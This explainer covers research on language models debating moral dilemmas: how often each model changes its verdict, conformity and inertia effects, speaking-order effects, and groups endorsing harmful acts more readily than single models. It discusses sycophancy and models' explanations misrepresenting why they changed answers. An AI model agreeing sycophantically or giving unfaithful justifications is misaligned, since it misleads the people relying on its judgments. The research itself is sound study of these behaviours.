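# Convergence when language models debate or deliberate about moral questions

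## What happens when language models debate a moral question, and what might their agreement show?

Researchers can have several large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, debate a question by letting each read the others' answers before it answers again. On moral questions, the models usually end up agreeing. Experiments on how they reach agreement are recent, and it is still unclear how much evidence their agreement provides about the moral question itself.

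Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had language models debate 1,000 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was at fault. In one dispute, a man living in the UK writes that his girlfriend wants them to visit Disneyland in Florida and calls it a dealbreaker. He doesn't want to go and would rather keep his savings for moving house. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered first and found him not at fault. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 both answered that no one was at fault, because the couple wanted different things. In the second round, Gemini kept its verdict and added that the girlfriend was holding the relationship hostage. In the third, it blamed both partners, the man for not having looked for a compromise. In the fourth, it changed its verdict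 to no one at fault, which the other two models had held throughout.

Convergence is the movement of answers towards one another during an exchange, whatever the cause. A model's peers are the other models taking part. In a debate, models state and defend answers to the same question, and may revise them. In a deliberation, models are instructed to reason together towards a shared judgment. Experiments often mix the two. For example, Sachdeva and van Nuenen tell each model that it will be "deliberating" with another agent, then set out the format of the "debate".

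### How an exchange runs

For each contribution, software calls a model separately and must resend anything from earlier rounds that the model should consider. The text it sends begins with a system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for the whole exchange. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment, the system prompt identified each model by number and defined five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or the post leaves out too much to tell. It also limited explanations to two paragraphs, prioritized finding the correct verdict over reaching consensus, and warned against switching to an incorrect verdict merely to agree. The dilemma followed, and after that the software passed along the other models' answers under labels such as "Agent 2", which did not reveal which company's model had written them.

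The exchange here ended at the first round in which all verdicts matched, or after the fourth round if they never did. This stopping rule can overstate agreement, because a model that wavers between two verdicts has to match its peer only once, and the exchange then ends before anyone can see whether the model would have switched back.

Other design choices can matter even more. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents representing different stakeholders deliberated about ethical questions. With a fixed list of actions and three rounds of plain debate, 6 per cent of the exchanges reached full consensus. When the procedure instead merged the agents' requested changes into a single proposal that each agent had to accept or reject, 95 per cent did. The two figures measure different kinds of agreement, because the agents in the second case only had to decide whether they could live with the proposal,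 which is an easier question.

The interaction protocol sets when each model speaks and whose answers it sees. In a synchronous debate, all models answer at once and see the others' answers only in the next round, so their first-round answers are independent. In a round-robin debate, the models answer in turn and see the answers already given in that round, so only the opening answer is independent. The Disneyland debate was a round-robin. GPT spoke third and began its first answer by agreeing with "Agent 2", which was Claude, so we can't tell from the transcript what GPT would have answered alone. Speaking order can matter a good deal. Claude and GPT settled in the first round far more often when Claude went first.

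Some experiments use several copies of one model, while others use models from different companies. Copies can give different answers to the same question because a model picks its words partly at random. But they share all their training, so agreement among three copies may amount to one opinion sampled three times. Models from different companies are closer to separate judges, though their training material overlaps to an extent that outsiders cannot measure.

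### From a judged contest to moral questions

Debate between AI systems began as a proposal for supervising machines that know more than their supervisors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements to win the vote of a human judge, who picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this line of argument, instead of everything that could be said about either place. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, a claim Irving and colleagues left for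 experiments to test.

Debaters in this design are not meant to converge, and one that drops its answer halfway loses. Irving and colleagues remark that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which continues work on the original idea, reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while weaker AI models acting as judges had no comparable gain in most settings.

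In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of one model answer a question separately, then gave each copy the others' answers and asked for an updated response. They usually used three copies and two rounds, with no judge and no contest between the copies. The method was meant to improve accuracy, and it did on the six reasoning and factual tasks they tried. The copies almost always arrived at a single answer, though nothing in the set-up guaranteed this. Du and colleagues called the models "agreeable" and suspected that training on instructions and human feedback was the cause. They also found that prompting each copy to be more stubborn about its own solution led to longer debates and better final answers, an early hint that models can agree quickly without reaching a good answer.

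Studies of language models debating moral questions appeared mainly from 2025. Sachdeva and van Nuenen recount that most earlier research on the models' values had put one question to one model and recorded the reply. By 2025, people were already using debate between models for many problems without a known solution. Companies sell debate-style systems for market research and for screening business deals. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) point to simulated debates on politics and city planning, which people use to explore policy trade-offs before the real deliberation.

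### Informational and normative influence

Psychologists have long studied why people conform to a group. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) described an experiment in which 123 students matched the lengths of lines after coached participants had unanimously chosen a wrong one. The students followed the group in 36.8 per cent of their choices, although people doing the task alone err less than 1 per cent of the time. Some who yielded had concluded that they were wrong and the others were right, while others had not wanted to spoil the results.

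In the same year, Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* named the two kinds of motive. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others report as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to meet others' expectations, or to fit in. Deutsch and Gerard varied Asch's task to separate the two. Students made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction when they answered face to face, and 5.92 when they answered by pressing a button behind a partition. The anonymous students had little reason to fear ridicule, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed much of their remaining error to informational influence. They then kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. The average doubled to 12.47, because the reward turned strangers into members of a team. The samples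 were small, with 13 to 15 students per condition.

People also conform on questions that have no right answer. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33 per cent on the line judgements and a conformity rate of 38 per cent on political opinions.

It is less clear whether the distinction applies to language models, because a program has no standing in a group to lose. Deutsch and Gerard considered machines only as a source of influence on people. They wrote that a person corrected by a measuring or computing machine is hardly under normative influence.

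Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for a behavioural counterpart. They had six models vote on whether a banana or an apple should decorate a room, assigned each model a private preference, and told it that its peers preferred the other fruit. Four of the six switched more often when the prompt described the ballot as named rather than anonymous. A fifth, GPT-5.1, hardly reacted to the named ballot but switched much more often once the prompt added that the vote would affect later evaluations. The models may simply be reproducing a pattern from the human writing they learned from, in which people vote differently when others are watching, so the result doesn't establish that they want acceptance. On either reading, the votes changed because of something unrelated to which fruit suits the room.

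Conformity means adopting an answer because peers hold it, and current models still do this. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six recent models on multiple-choice questions about which word was missing from a sentence. Each model answered each question 100 times alone and 100 times after being told that the other participants had all chosen a particular word. With ten invented participants, the share of answers matching the group rose by an average of 49 percentage points when the model sometimes produced the group's word unprompted. The share rose by 30 points for words the model had never produced but which were close in meaning to its favourite, and did not rise for words with a very different meaning. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou liken the first case to informational influence and the other two to normative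 influence, but say the labels do not imply that models experience social pressure. If the pattern holds for moral verdicts, peers should have the most effect on contested dilemmas, where a model already gives some weight to more than one answer.

### Three explanations of agreement

The three models may have ended up agreeing about the Disneyland trip because they had the same leanings from the start, because they were swayed by one another's verdicts, apart from the reasons behind them, or because they responded to good reasons.

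Shared leanings are easiest to see in the first round of synchronous debates, before any model has seen a peer's answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose their 1,000 dilemmas because human commenters disagreed about them most, yet Claude and GPT gave the same first-round verdict on 66 per cent, and Claude and Gemini on 53 per cent. GPT cleared the poster and blamed the other party in 79 per cent of its debates with Claude, and Claude did so in 56 per cent. If each model had drawn its verdicts at random, at its own overall frequencies, the two would still have matched about 47 per cent of the time. For Claude and Gemini the same calculation gives about 36 per cent. Both pairs agreed more often than this, so the models do respond to the details of the cases in similar ways, but a large part of their agreement reflects a common tendency to side with the poster.

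A model may also change its verdict late in a debate without a peer's influence. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran Gemini alone, under a different prompt, its verdict matched its first-round debate verdict on only about 54 per cent of the dilemmas. Given that inconsistency, Gemini might have changed its verdict on the couple even with no other model in the exchange. Studies therefore need a self-reflection control, in which a model reconsiders its answer without seeing any peer's.

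Models may converge through mutual influence rather than good reasons, meaning that a model adopts a verdict because its peers hold it, and would have done so even if they had defended it badly or not at all. Before Gemini changed its verdict, it had read "no one at fault" six times from two peers, and no other model agreed with it. In its last message, Gemini also said it was "reverting" to that verdict, which it had never held. This slip proves little, but it is a reason not to rely on a model's explanation of why it changed its verdict.

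The same transcript can look like persuasion. Gemini objected that making a holiday a dealbreaker was an unreasonable demand. Claude replied that the girlfriend was forcing nothing on anyone and was being honest about what mattered to her, and Gemini conceded this point in its final message. But Claude had already called the girlfriend's stance her prerogative in the first round, and Gemini had read that and kept its position.

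More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Common training may make two models receptive to the same argument, and a good argument may also be the one the majority supports. A peer's verdict can itself be a reason to agree if the peer tends to be correct, and informational influence works well when models defer to a peer for that reason.

With an arithmetic problem, an experimenter can at least check whether the models moved to the right answer. Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model counted 225 gems and the other 595. After reading its peer's solution, the first copy changed its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. Like Gemini, it reached its peer's answer by way of an intermediate one. The correct total is 595 (175 + 140 + 280), so this was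 a beneficial adoption, a move from wrong to right under a peer's influence. If the second copy had adopted the first's answer instead, the adoption would have been harmful. Counting both kinds of move over hundreds of problems shows whether debate favours correct answers or merely popular ones.

Moral questions have no answer key, so nobody can sort the moves in this way. Philosophers dispute whether moral questions have correct answers at all, but even someone who is certain that there is a right verdict on the Disneyland trip has nowhere to look it up. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose these dilemmas because the forum's members were split on them, so the forum cannot supply an answer key either.

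Pitre and colleagues conclude that agreement alone should not count as success, because it can come from imitation, one participant's dominance, or sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to against its own best judgment. They score the course of a debate as well as its outcome, and their scores match human raters' preferences among debates more closely than consensus does. One of their measures records how often a model moves towards the position its peers held in the previous round, and weights each move by how well the model justified it. A model might move because it was outnumbered or because it met a sound argument. The weight is the only part of the measure that can separate these cases, and it is assigned by another language model that grades the reasoning.

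## How often do models change their moral verdicts, and who moves towards whom?

Even without an answer key, researchers can count how often each model changes its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did this for more than 30,000 debates on their 1,000 Reddit disputes. They have since revised the study and renamed it *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. A 2025 workshop abstract, *Conformity, Inertia, and Value Alignment in Multi-Turn LLM Deliberation*, describes the same experiment.

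The disputes come from the first three months of 2025, so they were probably not in the models' training data. The main debaters were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Answering at the same time

In synchronous debates, each pair agreed at once on more than half of the dilemmas and settled most of the others later.

| Pair | Agreed in round 1 | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
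|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The published figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103 per cent, so one of them must be slightly wrong. The last column gives the share of all dilemmas on which a model gave up its first verdict. A debate ends immediately if the two models agree at the start, so these changes all come from dilemmas on which they first disagreed.

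GPT rarely changed its verdict. It reached a late agreement with Gemini on about 290 dilemmas but changed its own verdict in only six debates, so Gemini alone must have changed in at least 284 of the 290. By the same reasoning, Claude alone changed in at least 214 of its roughly 245 late agreements with GPT. Claude and Gemini changed their verdicts about equally often when they debated each other.

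This strongly affected the outcomes because the models started with different leanings. GPT mostly sided with the poster, while Gemini blamed only the poster in about a third of its first answers. When paired with GPT, Gemini's most common change was from blaming the poster to blaming the other party, and Claude's was from blaming both to blaming the other party. The verdicts the pairs agreed on were therefore much like GPT's first answers.

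GPT was also the steadiest model when it answered alone, so these results don't show that it argued better. In the solo runs by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, GPT's verdict matched its first-round debate verdict in 85 to 87 per cent of cases and Claude's in 71 to 78 per cent, both far more often than Gemini's. The change of prompt seems to have affected Gemini most. It blamed both parties in about a quarter of its solo verdicts, but in only 6 or 7 per cent of its first answers in debates.

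Plain inconsistency therefore probably accounts for some of the changes in debates. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), copies of GPT-4o changed 37 per cent of their answers to disputed factual questions when they reconsidered them without seeing a peer's answer. Small changes to a post can also change a model's moral verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models treated a narrator's self-criticism as honest disclosure and as grounds for more blame, and treated self-justification with scepticism.

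### Answering in turn

Of the three models, GPT was the least likely to change its verdict when both models in a debate answered at once, but the most likely to follow its peer in round-robin debates, where they answered in turn. When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90 per cent of debates ended in the first round, compared with 66 per cent when both answered at once. About 90 per cent also ended in the first round when Gemini spoke second, whether the first speaker was Claude or GPT.

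When GPT spoke first and Claude second, only about 40 per cent of debates ended in agreement in the first round. The two agreed 66 per cent of the time when neither saw the other's answer, so reading GPT's verdict first apparently made Claude less likely to match it.

When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in agreement, and the speaking order affected the verdict. When GPT opened and Claude came last, more than 70 per cent of the dilemmas ended with the poster cleared and the other party blamed. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second, presumably because Claude gave its own verdict and the last speaker then had two different verdicts to consider.

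*When Order Matters* (2026) distinguishes this kind of order effect from the familiar one in which a model's judgment depends on where a piece of text appears in its prompt. Changing the order of speakers also changes what they write, because each speaker responds to the answers before theirs. Two groups with the same members and the same dilemma can therefore have quite different discussions.

The reversal also suggests that the quality of Claude's arguments was not enough to change GPT's verdicts. GPT read Claude's arguments in both protocols, but in synchronous debates it changed its verdict on only 3 per cent of the dilemmas. An argument may have more force before a model has taken a position, as it often does with people, in which case the outcome depends on timing as well as on the argument.

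### Measuring inertia and conformity

To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to the verdicts. For each contribution, it gives every possible verdict a score made up of five terms:

score = baseline + dilemma + α × (own last verdict) + γ₁ × (earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (this round)

The baseline is the debater's general preference for that verdict. The dilemma term reflects how strongly the story favours it, whichever model is judging. The "own last verdict" term equals 1 if the debater gave this verdict in the previous round and 0 otherwise, so α measures inertia. The last two terms count how often peers have given the verdict in earlier rounds and in the current round, respectively, so γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity. The current-round count is always zero in a synchronous debate. The probability of each verdict is e raised to the power of its score, divided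 by the sum of these values across all verdicts.

The coefficients are easier to read as odds ratios, the factors by which each influence multiplies the odds of a verdict. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 75 per cent.

| Influence on the odds of a verdict | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave it in the previous round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
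| A peer gave it in an earlier round | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| A peer gave it earlier in the same round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

To see how the factors combine, suppose there are only two verdicts, "at fault" and "not at fault", and the dilemma favours neither. GPT leans 3 to 1 towards "not at fault", so alone it gives that verdict 75 per cent of the time. If it answers after a peer that has just said "at fault", its odds of saying "not at fault" fall by a factor of 9.20, from 3 to about 0.33, which is a probability of about 25 per cent.

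In a synchronous debate, GPT has already answered "not at fault" before it reads the same peer. In the second round, its own earlier verdict multiplies the odds of "not at fault" by 8.31, and the peer's verdict divides them by 1.30. The odds become 3 × 8.31 ÷ 1.30, or about 19 to 1, so GPT keeps its verdict about 95 per cent of the time.

The same arithmetic suggests that some apparent persuasion is a model returning to its usual answer. If Claude has the same 3 to 1 leaning but happens to say "at fault" in the first round while its peer says "not at fault", its chance of switching in the second round is about 50 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without the peer's verdict. For Gemini the chance is about 52 per cent either way, because the factor for peers' earlier verdicts is almost exactly 1. Gemini changed its verdict most often in synchronous debates, but its peers' verdicts in earlier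 rounds had no measurable effect on it.

That last result needs some caution. The dilemma term is estimated from the same debates as the other terms, so if GPT persuades Gemini to clear a poster of blame, part of GPT's effect may be counted in the dilemma term. The conformity terms also count only verdicts, although each verdict came with an explanation. The factor of 9.20 is thus the effect of reading a peer's whole answer, and the effect of the reasons can't be separated from that of the verdict.

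The size of these factors depends on the statistical model. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added a term for differences between individual debates, GPT's inertia factor dropped to about 6.1 and its same-round conformity factor to about 6.2, though the differences between the language models largely remained. The fit improved further when they let inertia and conformity interact, because a language model is more likely to keep its verdict if a peer has also given it. The simpler version also assumes that each additional peer multiplies the odds by the same amount. This is doubtful, since *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that language models switched far less often against a divided group than against a unanimous one.

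### Do the models' reasons converge too?

Models that come to share a verdict also come to cite more of the same values. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. They measured the overlap between two explanations by dividing the number of shared values by the number of distinct values across both. For example, two lists of five values with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43.

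In debates that began in disagreement and ended in agreement, the average score rose from 0.27–0.35 in the first round to 0.42–0.45 in the last. In debates where the models never agreed, it rose only slightly, to about 0.3. Claude and Gemini often adopted the values GPT favoured, which centred on personal liberty, while the value GPT most often adopted from them was empathy and understanding.

This could mean that the models persuaded each other about what mattered in the dispute and so changed their verdicts, or that they changed their verdicts first and then gave the reasons that usually go with the new ones. For example, a model that has cleared someone of blame for refusing a request will naturally mention personal boundaries, whatever led it to that verdict.

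Two details of the experiment favour the second reading. First, the models had to state their verdict before explaining it in each message, and none of them reasoned at length before answering. The written explanation could not have produced the verdict above it, although it could influence what both models wrote in later rounds. Second, models that agreed on a verdict scored between 0.42 and 0.48 on average, and most of these agreements came in the first round, before either model had read the other's messages. Debate brought the models' cited values about as close together as those of models that agreed independently, which is what one would expect if values simply came with verdicts.

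*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) warns that a model can give a fluent moral justification that played no causal role in its answer, and cites earlier evidence that models' explanations can misrepresent what drove their predictions. A shared verdict also does not guarantee shared reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) describes a case involving a toll booth and a stolen car in which people and models all rejected an excuse. Most of the people rejected it because it was irrelevant to the duty in question, whereas the models responded to the wrongness of stealing the car. Rising overlap in values is therefore some evidence that the models' stated positions moved closer together, but not that the values caused the move.

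The measurement is also rough. A human's labels for 100 of the explanations overlapped with Gemini's by only 0.53, and Gemini's labels from a second pass overlapped with its first set by 0.64. The list of values came from people's conversations with Claude, so it may capture some kinds of moral reasoning better than others.

### Changing the instructions and the models

When Sachdeva and van Nuenen deleted the instruction to put the correct verdict ahead of consensus, the models changed their verdicts as often as before. When they instead told the models that consensus and correctness were equally important, all three changed their verdicts more often. GPT showed the largest increase but remained the least flexible.

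Under the new prompt, failures to agree fell from 17.4 to 7.3 per cent for GPT and Gemini and from 9.4 to 6.2 per cent for Claude and GPT, but rose slightly from 11.5 to 12.9 per cent for Claude and Gemini. Sachdeva and van Nuenen nevertheless write that consensus did not rise. A third prompt told the models to concentrate on convincing their opponent, and failures rose for every pair, to between 15 and 24 per cent. GPT's resistance to changing its verdicts therefore depends partly on its instructions, and a rate of agreement from one experiment is weak evidence of what the same models would do under another prompt.

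The models' vocabulary was easier to change than their behaviour. When GPT was told to emphasise empathy and understanding, it cited that value in nearly half of its messages, up from about a quarter, but the debates stayed about as long and verdicts changed about as often.

Another 15,000 debates included open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3.2 resembled GPT in synchronous debates. It cleared the poster and blamed the other party in 91 per cent of its verdicts and rarely changed them, with an inertia factor of about 9.9. But it did not share GPT's tendency to follow the previous speaker, so strong inertia in one protocol evidently does not predict conformity in another. When a peer had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one roughly halved.

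A model that often changes its verdict can still fail to reach agreement. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 changed its verdict more often than any other model, at 45 per cent, yet it failed to reach agreement in 28 to 31 per cent of its debates, compared with 8 to 15 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model often changed its verdict without ending up in agreement with its partner, which may reflect a limited ability to follow a debate.

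Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once. With 1,000 dilemmas the averages should be stable, but a rerun could give a different result for any particular dispute. They also note that newer models, which reason before answering, have superseded the ones they tested.

### Debates between personas

Giving models personas changes how readily they agree. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 relationship disputes, again from the Reddit forum, on which human judges had split evenly. The study assigned agents personas combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and paired personas that had disagreed when answering alone. Each pair argued in turn for up to five rounds. After each turn, the speaker rated who was more to blame on a five-point scale, and the debate stopped once the ratings were close.

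Ideology and personality made the most difference. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, whose debates also ran longer. Personas high in openness and agreeableness also agreed more often, partly because they gave way. When a debate ended in agreement, personas low in both traits were more likely to have kept their original answer. A high rate of agreement can therefore occur because participants change their answers easily, even if none of them is especially persuasive.

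Liu and colleagues also found that the models grew more confident during the debate. The probability a model gave to its chosen rating rose whether or not the rating had changed. The models' scores for the strength of the arguments fell, most for appeals to emotion and least for appeals to logic. A model's confidence at the end of a debate is therefore a poor guide to how much it has learned from it.

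Reversing the order of the speakers had no significant effect on agreement or confidence, which seems to conflict with the round-robin results. The results probably differ because both agents in this experiment gave a rating before the debate began, whereas the second speaker in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's round-robin debates had no earlier answer to stick to. GPT and Gemini conformed most in that setting.

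Huang, Pi and Mougan (2024) tested one-way persuasion in *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*. They had one model choose between two actions in each of 100 morally ambiguous scenarios, then instructed a second model to talk it into the other action. Of the eight models tested, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their choice in almost half of the scenarios, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. The models differed much more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others.

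The persuader always argued against the model's first choice, so these changes cannot all have been towards the option with the better case. But the persuaded models did not simply comply. When Huang and colleagues set Llama 3.1 70B to persuade Claude 3 Haiku, Haiku's probability of choosing a given action shifted by 0.49 on average in ambiguous scenarios, but only 0.06 in scenarios with a clear answer. All of these models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

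### Do newer models behave the same way?

No one seems to have directly replicated the Reddit debates with the leading models of 2026, but two studies from that year come close.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models including Gemini 3, Qwen 3.5 and the older GPT-4.1 on 710 disputes from the same forum. Each group consisted of copies of one model, but each copy received only some of the facts and an assigned view on whether the post's author was wrong. Their positions moved closer together over three rounds of discussion. In 66 to 76 per cent of cases, the final majority matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. So the groups tended to move away from their assigned disagreement and back towards the model's usual answer.

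The groups also dropped relevant facts during the discussion. Wan and colleagues had a language model mark the facts whose omission could change the judgment, then checked which ones still appeared in any agent's message. After three rounds, the Gemini and Qwen groups retained a little over three quarters of these facts, and the GPT-4.1 groups less than half. It is hard to attribute the groups' agreement to pooling evidence when they no longer mentioned some of it.

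*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer models: Qwen3.8-27B, Thinking Machines' Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6. The 50 questions came from international opinion surveys, such as whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Few were dilemmas like those from Reddit, but none had an answer key either. Each model answered alone, then debated with one or two others under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile.

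The tone of the instructions changed how often replies reported strong agreement with the peer's message, but hardly changed the models' answers. Strong agreement was reported in 71 to 96 per cent of replies under friendly instructions and 10 to 19 per cent under hostile ones. Across all the set-ups, models ended with the option they had first chosen in 92 to 97 per cent of comparisons. When Qian secretly instructed one debater to oppose whatever its partner had said, the partner changed its answer in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent without the instruction.

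These rates are much closer to GPT-4.1's in synchronous debates than to Claude's or Gemini's. The comparison is loose because Qian did not select questions that would divide the models, and a model has little reason to change its answer when its peer already shares it. But another measurement also suggests that the models tend to keep their answers. Before Qwen had said anything, it gave the option it would go on to choose an average probability of 46 per cent. Once its answer was part of the conversation, that rose to 93 per cent, and Inkling's rose from 78 to 99 per cent. Qian attributes these increases to the models having stated an answer, not to the debate.

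All of Qian's debaters answered independently before they read any other debater's answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the newer models, like GPT-4.1, would adopt a peer's verdict if they read it before giving their own.

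## Can a group of models settle on a moral position its members would not take alone?

When GPT-4.1 and Gemini debated the Reddit disputes by answering at the same time, almost all of their late agreements were on GPT's initial verdict. But a group can also reach a position that none of its members held at the start. Pairs and triads of models that talked through a dilemma came to accept acts they rate as worse when alone. A different effect occurs in simulated populations of 50 agents, where each agent sees only which side the others support. There, a large majority can keep agents on a side they would leave if the others were evenly divided.

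### Pairs and triads

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on dilemmas in which someone can protect many people by harming one. A utilitarian judgement favours the act with the best overall outcome, while a deontological judgement treats some acts as wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. In one dilemma, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease and has no legal way to prevent it. In the "personal" version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient; in the "impersonal" version, pressing a hospital override that will automatically end the patient's life.

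A model working alone wrote one argument and rated the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds. They were told to aim for consensus and invited to adjust their views if the arguments warranted it. Each copy then wrote a final argument and rating, described in the prompt as private, so a copy that had only gone along with the others during the discussion was free to return to its own view. The main comparison is between these private ratings and the solo ones.

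The groups rated the harmful acts as more acceptable than the same models did alone, which the researchers call a "utilitarian boost". They measured it with an ordinal regression, a method for ratings whose steps may not be equally spaced. The pooled coefficient was 0.31 in log odds, so the odds that a rating fell above any given point on the scale were about 1.36 (e^0.31) times as high in groups as alone.

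Nearly all of this effect came from the personal dilemmas, where Keshmirian and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.635 (an earlier version of the study gave 0.594). If a model working alone rated such an act 5 or higher 20 per cent of the time, that coefficient would raise the share to about 32 per cent. For impersonal dilemmas the coefficient was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The pooled figure lies about halfway between the two, so it describes neither kind of dilemma well.

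All six models moved in the same direction, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Group minus solo, in log odds | Odds of a higher rating multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 1.8 |

GPT-4.1's shift appeared only in groups of three or four. Across the models overall, though, adding a third participant did not strengthen the effect. On personal dilemmas, the coefficient was 0.74 for pairs and 0.55 for triads.

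In one discussion from the experiment, two copies considered a case in which an enemy doctor in an occupied country demands one of a parent's two children for a lethal experiment and will take both if the parent refuses. Over six rounds, their ratings of the choice to hand over a child rose. The copy that spoke first gave 2, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the second gave 3, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 6. In private afterwards, the first gave 7 and the second gave 6.

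The copies justified their early increases with a relevant reason, that the parent was acting under duress, but the first copy had already mentioned this when it gave its rating of 2. Later messages mostly repeated earlier ones, often in the same words. When the second copy moved from 5 to 6, it suggested that the parent might grow from the experience and that the scores might still underestimate the situation's complexity, though complexity isn't a reason to raise a rating rather than lower it. Each copy also cited the other's higher score as support for its own next increase. We can't tell from one transcript how common this is, but it shows that a long exchange can contain few new arguments.

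### What changes in the models' judgements

A higher rating for poisoning the patient could mean that a model cares more about the people the patient would infect, objects less to killing, or has become more willing to approve of any intervention. Keshmirian and colleagues used two instruments from moral psychology to distinguish between these explanations.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures two attitudes that people often treat as one. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone, including strangers. Instrumental harm is willingness to accept harming someone for a greater good. A person who gives a kidney to a stranger shows impartial beneficence, but may still be horrified at the idea of a surgeon taking one by force.

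The results for impartial beneficence conflict. The abstract of the published paper mentions "enhanced impartiality" in some groups, and Keshmirian and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's groups as more oriented towards beneficence. But in the earlier version's scores, impartial beneficence fell in five of the six models, including GPT-4.1, while the accompanying text reports an overall rise. Either one set of scores uses the opposite sign or the description is wrong. The scores for instrumental harm are clearer, rising significantly in every model except Qwen3. Since Qwen3 still had the second-largest shift on the dilemmas, a general tolerance for harm can't explain every model's behaviour.

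The second instrument, the CNI model, estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a preference for inaction (I). It varies whether acting has the better outcome and whether moral norms favour acting.

| Acting has the better outcome | Norms favour acting | A judge who weighs only outcomes | A judge who weighs only norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Approves | Approves |
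| Yes | No | Approves | Rejects |
| No | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| No | Yes | Rejects | Approves |

A judge with a strong preference for inaction would reject the act in all four rows. The familiar sacrificial dilemmas all belong in the second row, so answers to them don't show whether someone cares a great deal about outcomes or cares little about norms.

In the earlier version's analysis of all six models combined, groups differed significantly from solo models only in the first row, where outcomes and norms both favour acting. That result is hardly evidence of a growing willingness to break rules, and its p-value of 0.045 is only weak evidence that groups and solo models differ at all.

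According to Keshmirian and colleagues, the models changed in different ways when grouped. Llama 3.3 groups preferred the greatest overall good even when that broke a norm, and Qwen3 and QwQ groups became more willing to endorse acting when it brought a benefit. Gemma 3 groups became more utilitarian only where the act stayed within moral norms. That is hard to reconcile with the results on sacrificial dilemmas, where Gemma 3 shifted most and where acting means killing or injuring someone. The shift in the ratings is therefore much better established than any explanation for it.

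The wording of the arguments changed too. An automated classifier marked disgust as the main emotion in 39 per cent of solo arguments and 19 per cent of group ones, while the neutral share rose from 37 to 51 per cent. A second classifier found approval in 12 per cent of solo arguments and 33 per cent of group ones. Some of that approval may have been for the other speaker rather than for the act, since nearly every message in the discussion about the two children thanks or praises the peer. Group messages also contained fewer hedges, negations and words that signal reasoning than solo arguments. These measures are crude, but they do not suggest that discussion made the arguments more careful.

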